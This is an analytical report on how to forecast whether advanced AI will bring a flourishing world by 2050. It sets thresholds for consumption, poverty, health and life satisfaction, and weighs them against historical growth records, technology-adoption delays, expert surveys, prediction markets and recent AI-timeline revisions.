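Because of the logarithm, an extra dollar adds less to a rich country's score than to a poor country's. Tripling income adds about 0.17 to the income score wherever the country starts, until it reaches the maximum. The maximums on the income and health scores are a serious drawback for judging a flourishing outcome. A country where people live to 95 gets the same health score as one where they live to 85, and no country gains anything from income above $75,000 per person. So although the index works well for distinguishing poor countries from rich ones, it works badly for distinguishing rich countries from those that AI might make possible.

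The Human Development Index (HDI) also shows that a baseline can be unstable. The world's HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). At the new pace, the world will reach UNDP's "very high" level around 2060 instead of around 2030. A threshold of "very high human development by 2050" would have seemed almost certain to be met a few years ago, but meeting it now would require faster progress.

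The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and the sociologist Byron Johnson lead the Global Flourishing Study, which measures flourishing by questionnaire. More than 200,000 people in 22 countries took part in the first round, and the researchers planned to question them again each year for five years. The twelve core questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10, include two on each of six subjects: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships, and financial and material security. In the first results, Indonesia had the highest average and Japan had the lowest, although Japan's life expectancy is among the highest in the world.

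This measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of "flourishing" than any index of income and schooling. It has practical weaknesses as a threshold for 2050, because it covers only 22 countries and the planned survey rounds end long before then. The average can also mislead. Someone who scores 9 on ten of the questions and 2 on both questions about money has an average of 7.8, the same as someone who scores 7.8 on everything, even though the first person may be about to lose her home.

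The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow proposed a more principled composite in *Beyond GDP?* (2016). They imagine a person who will live in some society without knowing who she will be there. Their measure, λ, is the factor by which everyone's consumption in a reference society would have to change for her to be indifferent between the two. In its simplest form:

ln λ = [(e₁ − e₀) / e₀] × [ū + ln c₁ + v(ℓ₁) − σ₁²/2] + ln(c₁/c₀) + [v(ℓ₁) − v(ℓ₀)] − (σ₁² − σ₀²)/2

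The subscript 0 marks the reference society and 1 the one being compared with it. Life expectancy is *e*, average consumption is *c*, *v*(ℓ) is the value of leisure time ℓ, and σ is the standard deviation of log consumption, which measures its spread. The constant *ū* sets how much a year of life is worth compared with consumption. The first term on the right is the value of the extra years of life, and the others are the gains in consumption and leisure and a penalty for greater inequality.

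In an invented example, a country's average consumption doubles from 1 to 2 between 2026 and 2050, and life expectancy rises from 80 to 88. Hours of work stay the same, and *ū* and the leisure term add up to 5. Inequality rises sharply, with σ going from 0.7 to 1.1, which raises the Gini index from about 38 to 56. The index runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 100, and the World Bank counts anything above 40 as high.

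| Part | Working | Contribution to ln λ |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lives | (8/80) × (5 + 0.69 − 0.61) | +0.51 |
| Consumption | ln 2 | +0.69 |
| Leisure | no change | 0 |
| Inequality | −(1.21 − 0.49)/2 | −0.36 |
| Total | | +0.84 |

Since e⁰·⁸⁴ is about 2.3, the country is 2.3 times as well off by this measure, more than the doubling of consumption alone would suggest. Yet on the log-normal curve, the person at the 20th percentile consumes no more than in 2026, and the person at the 10th consumes 16% less. The measure includes a sizeable penalty for inequality, but longer average lives outweigh it. If the constant is 3 instead of 5, the factor falls to 1.9.

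Any composite can hide a failure like this, because adding or multiplying the parts lets a large gain in one offset a loss in another. In UNDP's latest figures, for example, the world's HDI rose slightly in 2025, but *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* reports that the number of people in multidimensional poverty, which covers deprivation in health, education and living standards, has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010. A composite is therefore more useful as a check on a forecast than as its threshold.

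### Three levels of outcome

The levels in the table are cumulative, so level 2 also requires meeting the thresholds for level 1, and level 3 requires meeting all six thresholds. Level 3 is the flourishing outcome, and its thresholds fill in the rewritten question. We chose the thresholds as an illustration. No official body uses them, and a forecaster with other values should change them. Each threshold applies to the average of 2048, 2049 and 2050.

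| Level | Measure | Now | 2050 baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large material gains | Median consumption per day | about $9.40 | about $14 | at least $28 |
| 1 | Life expectancy | 73.8 years | 77 to 78 | at least 82 |
| 2. Gains reach the poorest fifth | People below $8.30 a day | 45% | 27% or more | at most 10% |
| 2 | People below $3.00 a day | 10% | 15% | at most 3% |
| 2 | Deaths under five per 1,000 births | about 37 | about 25 | at most 12 |
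| 3. Lives rated clearly better | Cantril ladder | 5.44 | about 5.5 | at least 6.0 |

The median of $28 a day is three times today's. It also matches the standard used in the World Bank's Prosperity Gap, which the Bank's *Poverty* page defines as the average shortfall from $28 a day. At this threshold, half the world's people would be at or above a level that the Bank treats as prosperous. Some readers will want a higher threshold because this is a modest life by the standards of a rich country. A global life expectancy of 82 would be more than two years above Europe's today.

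The first poverty threshold tests whether the poor gain in proportion to people in the middle. A tenth of humanity now lives on less than $3.00. For only a tenth to live on less than $8.30, consumption at the 10th percentile must rise to about 2.8 times its current level, close to the tripling required in the middle. The baseline of 27% assumes that everyone gains equally, which looks optimistic given Mahler's projection. The stricter line at $3.00 is necessary because the world could meet the first threshold even if the poorest 10% gained nothing. For child deaths, the threshold of 12 is slightly better than the 13 that the world would reach if the 2000 to 2015 pace of improvement resumed and lasted.

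The 6.0 on the ladder is the hardest number to defend. Finland, the highest-scoring country, is at 7.764, according to Workplace Insight's *Finland is yet again the world's happiest country. UK and Canada slide*, so reaching 6.0 would close about a quarter of the gap between today's world average and Finland's. That is a clear rise for a measure that has hardly moved in a decade, but it may not make lives as a whole "far better", and a stricter forecaster could reasonably ask for 6.5. Level 3 also keeps the condition that the poorest fifth rate their lives higher than in 2025.

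### Missing and revised data

Statistical offices can change a result without any change in people's lives. ONE Campaign's *Poverty's meteoric rise* (2025) reports that when the World Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 in June 2025, the number of extremely poor people rose from 713 million to 838 million. Our World in Data points out that the Bank also changed its estimates of people's incomes at the same time.

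Smaller corrections are routine. A later update on the World Bank data blog raised the 2024 count of extremely poor people by about 22 million, to 839 million, and in March 2026 the World Bank (2026) raised the 2024 share from 10.3% to 10.4%. Two days later it corrected its estimates for 2026 because it had filled in some wrong values for countries without surveys, according to the World Bank's *Data Updates* (2026). For 2026, the United Nations gives a count of 826 million and the World Bank's report gives 811 million. The table gives rules for missing and revised data.

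| Measure | Data source | If data are missing | If the source revises them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median consumption and both poverty shares | World Bank, Poverty and Inequality Platform | Use the latest year from 2046 on for which recent surveys cover half the people in poorer economies | After a change of price base, use the lines that had 45% and 10% of people below them in 2026, and three times the 2026 median |
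| Life expectancy | United Nations, *World Population Prospects* | Use IHME's estimate, adjusted for the usual gap between the two series | Use the first edition with estimates for all three years and ignore later ones |
| Deaths under five | United Nations child mortality estimates, published by UNICEF and WHO | Use the rate in *World Population Prospects* | Same rule as for life expectancy |
| Cantril ladder | Gallup World Poll | Average the years available if each covers at least 100 countries; otherwise leave level 3 undecided | Use the first published scores; accept another poll only if it asks the same question |

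The rule on survey coverage is adapted from the World Bank, which labels its poverty values for 2019 as projections because surveys around that year covered less than half the population of low-income and lower-middle-income economies. Without such a rule, a judge in 2051 might settle the question using a model's estimates for countries that nobody had surveyed for years. If the poll behind the ladder ends, leaving that result undecided is better than scoring it as a failure, because losing the poll isn't evidence that people are unhappy.

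### One changed threshold

Suppose that in 2048 to 2050 the world has a median of $30 a day and a life expectancy of 83. Some 9% of people live on less than $8.30 a day and 2% on less than $3.00, and 11 in every 1,000 children die before age five. The ladder score is 6.2, and the poorest fifth rate their lives higher than in 2025. This world meets every threshold and reaches level 3. If the ladder threshold had been 6.5, the same world would reach only level 2, and a forecast of 90% for the flourishing outcome would score badly instead of well.

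Forecasters should therefore give probabilities for at least two thresholds on the measure most likely to decide the result. For example, one might give 12% for a ladder score of 6.0 with all the other criteria in place, and 3% for 6.5. Readers could then see that raising the threshold by half a point on a survey scale changes the forecast by a factor of four, perhaps more than any disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive.

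## What history says about gains of this size

Meeting the thresholds by 2050 would mean tripling the median person's consumption, adding about eight years to life expectancy and cutting extreme poverty by more than two-thirds. Several countries have made gains of that size within about 25 years. The world as a whole has made some of these gains that quickly, but it has never come close to tripling its income in that time.

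### The fastest national gains

*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) lists 28 episodes since 1950 in which a country's income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years. Only South Korea (29 years), Taiwan (32) and China (33 by 2010, when the data end) kept up that pace for more than 25 years. Their growth rates imply that, over 25 years, income per person rose to about 7.5 times its starting level in China (1985–2010), 5.5 times in South Korea (1966–1991) and just over 5 times in Taiwan (1962–1987). Japan's income per person grew by 9% a year from 1959 to 1970 and more slowly afterwards, reaching about four times its 1959 level by 1984.

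A table from the IMF (2008) covers longer periods. In Japan, income per person rose from $3,500 in 1950 to $39,600 in 2005. In South Korea it rose from $1,100 in 1960 to $13,200 in 2005, and in China from $105 in 1961 to $1,400 in 2005. The Chinese figures are the least certain. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, revised estimates of China's annual growth are generally lower than the official ones.

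The next table compares the fastest gains with the thresholds. The poverty figures come from the World Bank and use its old line of $1.90 a day, so only the size of the fall can be compared with today's numbers.

| Measure | Needed by 2050 | A very fast national gain | A very fast world gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 times (median consumption) | 7.5 times, China, 1985–2010 | about 2 times, 1950–1975 |
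| Life expectancy | from 74 to 82 | from 52 to 73, Japan, 1947–1972 | from about 46 to about 58, 1950–1975 |
| Extreme poverty | from 10% to 3% | from 66% to under 1%, China, 1990–2015 | from 36% to 10%, 1990–2015 |

All four Asian economies would have passed the income threshold easily, assuming that median income grew as much as average income. For health, South Korea is a better comparison than Japan because its life expectancy started at the world's current level. It rose from about 74 years in 1995 to about 82 in 2015, which is the whole required gain.

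Some fast gains are recoveries from disaster, so they are weak evidence about the effects of new technology. Werker (2012) found 33 episodes of double-digit economic growth between 1960 and 2010, including Liberia's from 1992 to 2004, when it was recovering from a catastrophic loss of income. Japan's rise in life expectancy after 1947 was also partly a recovery, because the war was part of the reason it was only 52 that year.

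### Why the world is harder than one country

South Korea could buy machines and use medicines that other countries had already developed and tested, but the world as a whole has no one else to copy. The world could still gain a lot if poor countries caught up with rich ones, but they would all have to do it at the same time, and the richest countries can advance only as fast as new knowledge allows.

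World income per person grew by almost 3% a year between 1950 and 1973, according to the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, and no comparable period was faster. That rate would double income in 24 years, but tripling it in that time would take 4.7% a year. Tooze, in *Chartbook 450*, calculates that China's growth between 1978 and 2022 added $25.3 trillion to its annual output, about seven times what Japan added in its surge. World income per person still grew by only about 2% a year during China's boom, even though around a fifth of humanity was getting richer at record speed. The median can rise faster than the average when people near the middle of the distribution live in fast-growing countries, as many did then, so these figures may slightly understate how fast the median could rise.

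The health record is less encouraging than it looks, because much of the gain in life expectancy after 1950 came from saving children, and each child saved adds decades to the total. Preventing every remaining death before the age of five would add less than three years to world life expectancy, so most of the eight years would have to come from adults living longer. World life expectancy rose by about seven years between 2000 and 2024, which is close to the required pace, but part of that gain came from a fall in child deaths that can't be repeated.

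The same difficulty applies to poverty. China accounts for a large part of the fall in the world's extreme poverty rate from 36% to 10%, and few of the people who are still extremely poor live in countries that are growing as China did.

### From a record to a starting probability

According to the *Growth Report*, 13 economies have grown by 7% a year or more for at least 25 years since 1950. If the population grows by 2% a year, income per person grows by about 5%, just enough to triple by 2050. Pritchett and Summers had usable data for 142 countries, so about 9% of countries have done something like it. They also summarize past growth as averaging 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If growth rates follow a normal curve, about 9% of them are above the 4.7% needed to triple income by 2050.

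For the world, the number of successes is zero, and a forecaster should not conclude that the probability is zero. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimated chance of success in the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

World income per person has not tripled in any of the eight quarter-centuries since 1820, so the rule gives a probability of 1/10, or 10%. Counting just the three since 1950 gives 20%, which is higher only because a shorter record contains less evidence. Counting all 81 since the year 1 gives about 1%.

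Starting in 1820 is reasonable because modern growth was under way by then, but 10% is probably too high. The rule uses only the number of successes and failures, so it doesn't reflect that income only doubled in the best quarter-century. A starting probability of about 5% seems fair for the income threshold, and anything from 1% to 10% is defensible. The flourishing outcome also requires the gains in health, poverty and life satisfaction, so its starting probability must be lower.

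A few very good years should not raise the estimate much. Pritchett and Summers find that a country growing five percentage points faster than average in one decade will, on average, grow only about one and a half points faster in the next. The typical episode of growth above 6% ended with a fall to about 2%. Their method can underestimate growth, though. It implied that China would grow roughly 3% to 5% a year over the following decade, but official figures show a little under 6%.

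### Why electricity and computers took decades to pay

Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, and factories began to use electric motors soon afterwards. Yet by 1900 motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. The share took about two more decades to reach half. By 1929, 45 years after the first factory motor, it was about 78% (Devine 1983). *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) made this delay famous among economists.

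Productivity took just as long to respond. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.

Factory owners had good reasons to wait. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Scrapping a plant that still worked did not pay, so many owners added electric motors to the old system, each turning a section of shafting for a group of machines. This saved some energy but changed little else.

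The large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They no longer needed heavy shafts or buildings strong enough to hold them up, so they could put up light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings, cheap power from large regional stations, and workers who could adapt to changing routines.

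David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the surge. The United States had largely closed its borders to European immigrants, and hourly wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour better just as the technology made it possible. Britain electrified its factories quickly once it had a national grid, but its productivity rose much less. In America, productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing over the decade, but by only about 22% in the private economy as a whole.

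Computers followed a similar path. David (1989) adapted a famous complaint about computers when he wrote in *Computer And Dynamo* that people in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Office and computing machinery provided 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and more than 13% by 1990. Growth in output per hour did not pick up until about 1995, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. It then rose by about one percentage point, to 2.5% a year, but the surge faded within a decade.

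If AI took as long as electricity to raise productivity, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the surge would begin in the 2060s. If it took as long as computers, the surge would begin around 2047, which is also too late for a flourishing outcome by 2050. David and Wright warn against using their comparison this way, because the pace depends on decisions people have yet to make. It is still fair to ask forecasters who expect much faster results what will replace the decades of rebuilding.

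### How fast AI is spreading

AI has reached users far faster than the electric motor did. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. These users already owned the phones and computers they needed, so they didn't have to rebuild anything first.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. In mid-2025, only about one American firm in ten told the US Census Bureau that it used AI to produce goods or services, although the share has grown since. The rise in requests to OpenAI's most capable models during 2026 suggests that firms already using AI are using it much more. But the data come from OpenAI, which sells the models, and cover only active business users, so they don't show how many other firms have started using AI.

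An office worker who uses a chatbot to draft the same report she has always written is in roughly the position of the factory owner who bolted a motor to the old shaft. The larger gain may require reorganizing the office so that it no longer needs the report. Unlike motors, AI can help design the new way of working, which could shorten the delay considerably. But AI's popularity alone is poor evidence that the delay has already shortened.

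The Clark Center asked economists whether a decade of AI use would substantially raise growth in the US and Western Europe over the following two decades, and several commented on this gap between invention and output. Nicholas Bloom wrote that "10 years is far too fast for any big invention to change GDP". Rick van der Ploeg was more hopeful and expected AI to create new possibilities as well as replace human work. Bloom's claim fits electricity and computers well, but he made it when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

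### Earlier forecasts of abundance

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted during the Depression that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. With four years left, he looks right, since income per person in Britain and the United States is four to six times its 1930 level. This growth happened even though he had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, and both occurred.

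Keynes's forecast for leisure was less accurate. He suggested that people might share out the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week", which would be 780 hours a year. The average worker in Britain and the United States worked about 2,300 hours a year around 1930, and now works about 1,500 in Britain and 1,800 in the United States. Hours have therefore fallen about half of the way to his figure in Britain and a third of the way in the United States. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes the shortfall to the well-off taking most of the gains since the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. Keynes offered another explanation when he wrote that the desire to be better off than other people might be impossible to satisfy.

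Keynes's success supports optimism about 2050 less than it may seem to. A four- to eightfold rise over a century requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Keynes saw that ordinary growth would continue through a slump, whereas tripling income by 2050 would require growth of more than twice his upper rate.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made a bolder set of forecasts in *The Year 2000* (1967), which lists a hundred technical innovations "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate them. The experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. They gave high marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers, and low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

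Kahn and Wiener appear to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, checks this against a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds equivalent to probabilities of 17% to 83%. They must therefore have given the first hundred higher probabilities. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but notes that many forecasts were vague and that nobody had asked other experts the same questions in 1967.

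Albright's panel found about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, far more than in other fields. The economist John Kay observes that anyone who extrapolated from the 1960s would have expected too much progress in materials, transport and drugs, and too little in one large area, apparently electronics. A forecaster can take this as mild support for bold predictions about what AI systems will do. But longer lives and higher consumption also depend on medicine, energy and construction, where the optimists of 1967 did badly.

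### Whether AI belongs to any past class

Many people who expect rapid change reject all of these comparisons because humans did the inventing throughout the past two centuries. People had to invent each improvement to the electric motor, for example, and the supply of trained people limited how fast new ideas arrived. They argue that advanced AI could do research itself, including research on AI, so building it would be more like adding millions of scientists than like inventing another machine. Estimates of how much growth would follow depend on models of accelerating growth, which a later section covers.

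One reply is that growth has changed speed before. Keynes thought that living standards at best doubled in the four thousand years before 1700, then rose about fourfold in Europe and the United States. Farming had earlier allowed a huge increase in population. These two changes give us a reference class for AI, but both took generations or longer to improve ordinary lives. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, and British workers' real wages rose little during the first half-century of industrialisation. If we use this class, with two cases in the 400 or so quarter-centuries since farming began, Laplace's rule gives a less than 1% chance of another change starting in any given quarter-century.

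That figure is too low for a forecaster who already has evidence that AI can do research, because it was calculated as if the next 25 years had been picked at random. Optimists can also point out that industrialisation spread much faster than farming, and that a third change might be faster still, though two cases are very little evidence for a trend.

The dispute is about what caused the delays. Engineers had solved the main scientific problems of electricity by the 1880s, and most of the next forty years went on power stations, factories and training. A machine that only did research would have saved few of those years, but one that could also plan factories, teach workers and operate robots might have saved many. So the past is a better guide if AI stays mainly in laboratories and offices than if it also takes over physical work.

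A forecaster can put this into numbers by starting from the 5% and estimating how many times as likely today's evidence about AI would be in a world headed for tripled income as in one that is not. If her estimate is six, odds of 1 to 19 become 6 to 19, or a 24% probability of reaching the income threshold. If her estimate is two, the probability is about 10%.

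## What existing forecasts say about the outcome and its timing

A forecaster who has taken a starting probability from history can check it against what other people expect. Some have estimated how good a world with advanced AI would be and others when such AI will arrive, and a forecast for 2050 needs both kinds of estimate.

### What AI researchers expect in the long run

The longest record comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which ask about the long-run effect of HLMI. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent assigned a 20% probability to "extremely good", the best of five categories, in 2016, and 10% in both 2022 and 2023. The 2022 figure is based on 559 answers and the 2023 figure on 2,704. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked the same question of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 took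 part, and the median was again 20%.

These four figures are unusually easy to compare because the wording hardly changed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The respondents changed a little more, since the 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML and the 2023 survey added four other venues, but people from the old and new venues held similar opinions. So AI researchers probably did become less hopeful between 2019 and the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, but it is hard to tell by how much. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move the median from 20% to 10%.

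A median of 10% is also easy to misread, because the median for each of the five categories is taken separately and the five don't have to add up to 100%. Zhang and colleagues' medians, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, which add up to 75%. Means can also differ a lot from medians. In 2023 the median for the worst category was 5% and the mean was 9%.

Individual answers varied widely, but in 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst category. Even among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave "extremely good" a probability of at least 5%.

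AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026) reports that round's findings on arrival dates and extinction, but gives no figure for "extremely good". The latest figure available for this report is therefore 10%, from October 2023, which respondents gave before most of the recent progress in AI.

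Surveys that ask how people feel about AI's future get more optimistic answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll that asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". About 20% were extremely optimistic and 52% somewhat optimistic. The 20% is a share of professors, who did not have to estimate the probability of a very good outcome.

### Odds on the five worlds

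The Metaculus question on Aaronson and Barak's five worlds uses the 2050 date and doesn't assume that HLMI will exist. On 7 November 2025, Metaculus users gave 30.6% to Futurama, 24.4% to AI-Dystopia and 19% to Singularia. The remaining 26% went to AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse. The odds had changed little since July 2025, when Futurama was at 27.1% and Singularia at 20%.

The two good worlds have a combined probability of about 50%, five times the researchers' median for "extremely good". Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions, because Futurama includes many futures that a survey respondent would call "on balance good". The odds don't show how much of Futurama would count as a flourishing outcome. If all of Singularia counts, the implied probability ranges from 19% if none of Futurama counts to about 50% if all of it does.

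Manifold's version of the question deserves less weight because it resolves in 2150, so traders earn very little for being right. Suppose the price of Singularia implies a 20% chance and a trader believes the chance is 30%. If she is right, her expected profit is half her stake, or about 0.3% a year until the market resolves. She could sell earlier, but her profit would then depend on what other traders believe rather than on what AI does.

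Winnings are also worth less in some worlds than in others. A trader who correctly bets on Paperclipalypse would be dead before she could collect, and in Singularia, where machines provide everything, she would have no use for the money. Prices for these two worlds should therefore be lower than the probabilities traders assign to them, and prices for the other three should be higher.

Metaculus users forecast for points, so this last problem affects them less, but they still have to wait until 2050 to learn how well they did. The question has a "spot scoring time" of 25 January 2024, three days after it opened. The spot score depends on the forecast a user had on that day, so it gives users no reason to update their forecasts later.

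### A large effect or a good one

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how much AI will matter and, separately, whether its effect will be good. It measured the size of the effect on Silver's scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, which made it the most likely level. They gave it a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

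When the institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. The experts' 57.5% can't be multiplied by their 35% for the top two levels to estimate the chance of a transformed and better world, because it is the share of experts who lean positive, not a probability that any of them gave. In addition, a "somewhat positive" effect may be small, and the experts who expect the largest effects may be the ones who fear them most.

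An expert can also call the overall effect positive while expecting serious losses. In the same survey, 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The experts' answer has some outside support. According to Portfolio, the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years. Only 17% of American adults agreed, far below the 42.0% in LEAP's public sample. The wording of the questions may explain part of this gap. LEAP's members of the public also answer questions about AI repeatedly, which could make them unlike a fresh sample of adults.

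The panel's estimates of the size of AI's effect have risen slowly. The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average level they expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than one level.

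### When advanced AI might arrive

Respondents to the fourth AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Researchers' expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in the eight years between the first survey and the fourth.

The date for the automation of all occupations also moved closer, but only to 2098. This is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They told respondents to both versions to consider feasibility, not adoption. This rules out the explanation that the occupations question also requires economic deployment, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the policy research organisation RAND, suggests. (Language models did the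 primary drafting of the RAND review, and its researchers checked and revised the text.) Grace and colleagues note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and that only the occupations question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

The survey also estimated timing indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If each area continued at that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for all occupations, which is some reason to prefer the earlier date.

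If HLMI arrived in 2042, eight years would remain before 2050, and the researchers do not expect immediate effects. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would be dramatically faster thirty years after. Anyone who accepts these estimates should doubt that HLMI arriving in the 2040s could transform most people's lives by 2050.

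LEAP asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the spring of 2026 the median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert sees a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but with a median year of 2047, so their figure for 2050 is slightly above 40%.

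LEAP's experts are thus less confident about 2050 than the AI Impacts respondents, even though AGI as LEAP defines it doesn't have to be able to wire a house or perform surgery. This may be partly because LEAP's question requires a product on the market that a majority of a panel recognises as AGI, while HLMI only has to be feasible. The AI Impacts respondents also assumed that nothing would seriously disrupt science, while LEAP's experts had to allow for wars and other setbacks.

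According to Grace and colleagues, the median date for AGI among Metaculus users moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. They also list older forecasts from explicit models. One model, which estimated the computing power needed by comparison with biological brains, had a median of 2052. Another, based on scanning and copying a human brain, gave 2064, and a third, based on the number of insights still missing, gave a date after 3000. The RAND review reports that newer models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s, and it finds that forecasts have moved earlier across surveys, markets and models.

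### The revision of November 2026

The shortest forecasts became even shorter in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November METR published its estimate that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

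Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new dates for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

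In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months.

The November dates come from several methods. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, puts the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Projecting researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and projecting Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027. The group's full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The agreement among these dates adds less support than it appears to, because the methods rely heavily on METR's report, Anthropic's account of its own work,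 and researchers' impressions of their own productivity.

Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong and look for the reason. The measured speed-up may instead be too high, which outsiders can't easily check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on the grounds that it would help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work.

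Some sympathetic readers also think the group has moved too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50% and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. He also thinks people should have revised their dates months earlier, based on the AI companies' statements about their own pace.

Whether such a system arrives in 2027 or 2032 makes little difference to a forecast for 2050, since at least 18 years would remain. The update matters more to a forecaster who had assumed an arrival in the 2040s, because the main uncertainty becomes what happens after AI arrives rather than when it arrives. Lifland and colleagues are pessimistic about this. They think companies are not on course to make a superhuman researcher share human aims, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international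 agreement. If governments and companies took that advice, AI would arrive later than in these forecasts, but a good outcome might become more likely.

### How the questions and samples shape the answers

In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, asking for a probability by a given year produced later HLMI dates than asking for a year. The way a question is asked can have a much larger effect when people have no experience to guide them. In a study by Karger and colleagues, described by Grace and colleagues, college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million among those who had first seen the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. But nobody has experience of an "extremely good" world, so the researchers' 10% estimate could also depend on the examples that come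 with the question.

The response rate fell from about 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in the fourth round, when it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. Such low rates are normal for surveys of this size and would distort the results only if the people who answered held different views from those who did not. To limit this risk in 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the subject in its invitations, and it found no sign of a large bias. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would surpass humans, and 10.3% about its social effects. The survey therefore seems not to have attracted mainly enthusiasts and campaigners, but most of the answers came from people who had not thought about the question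 in depth.

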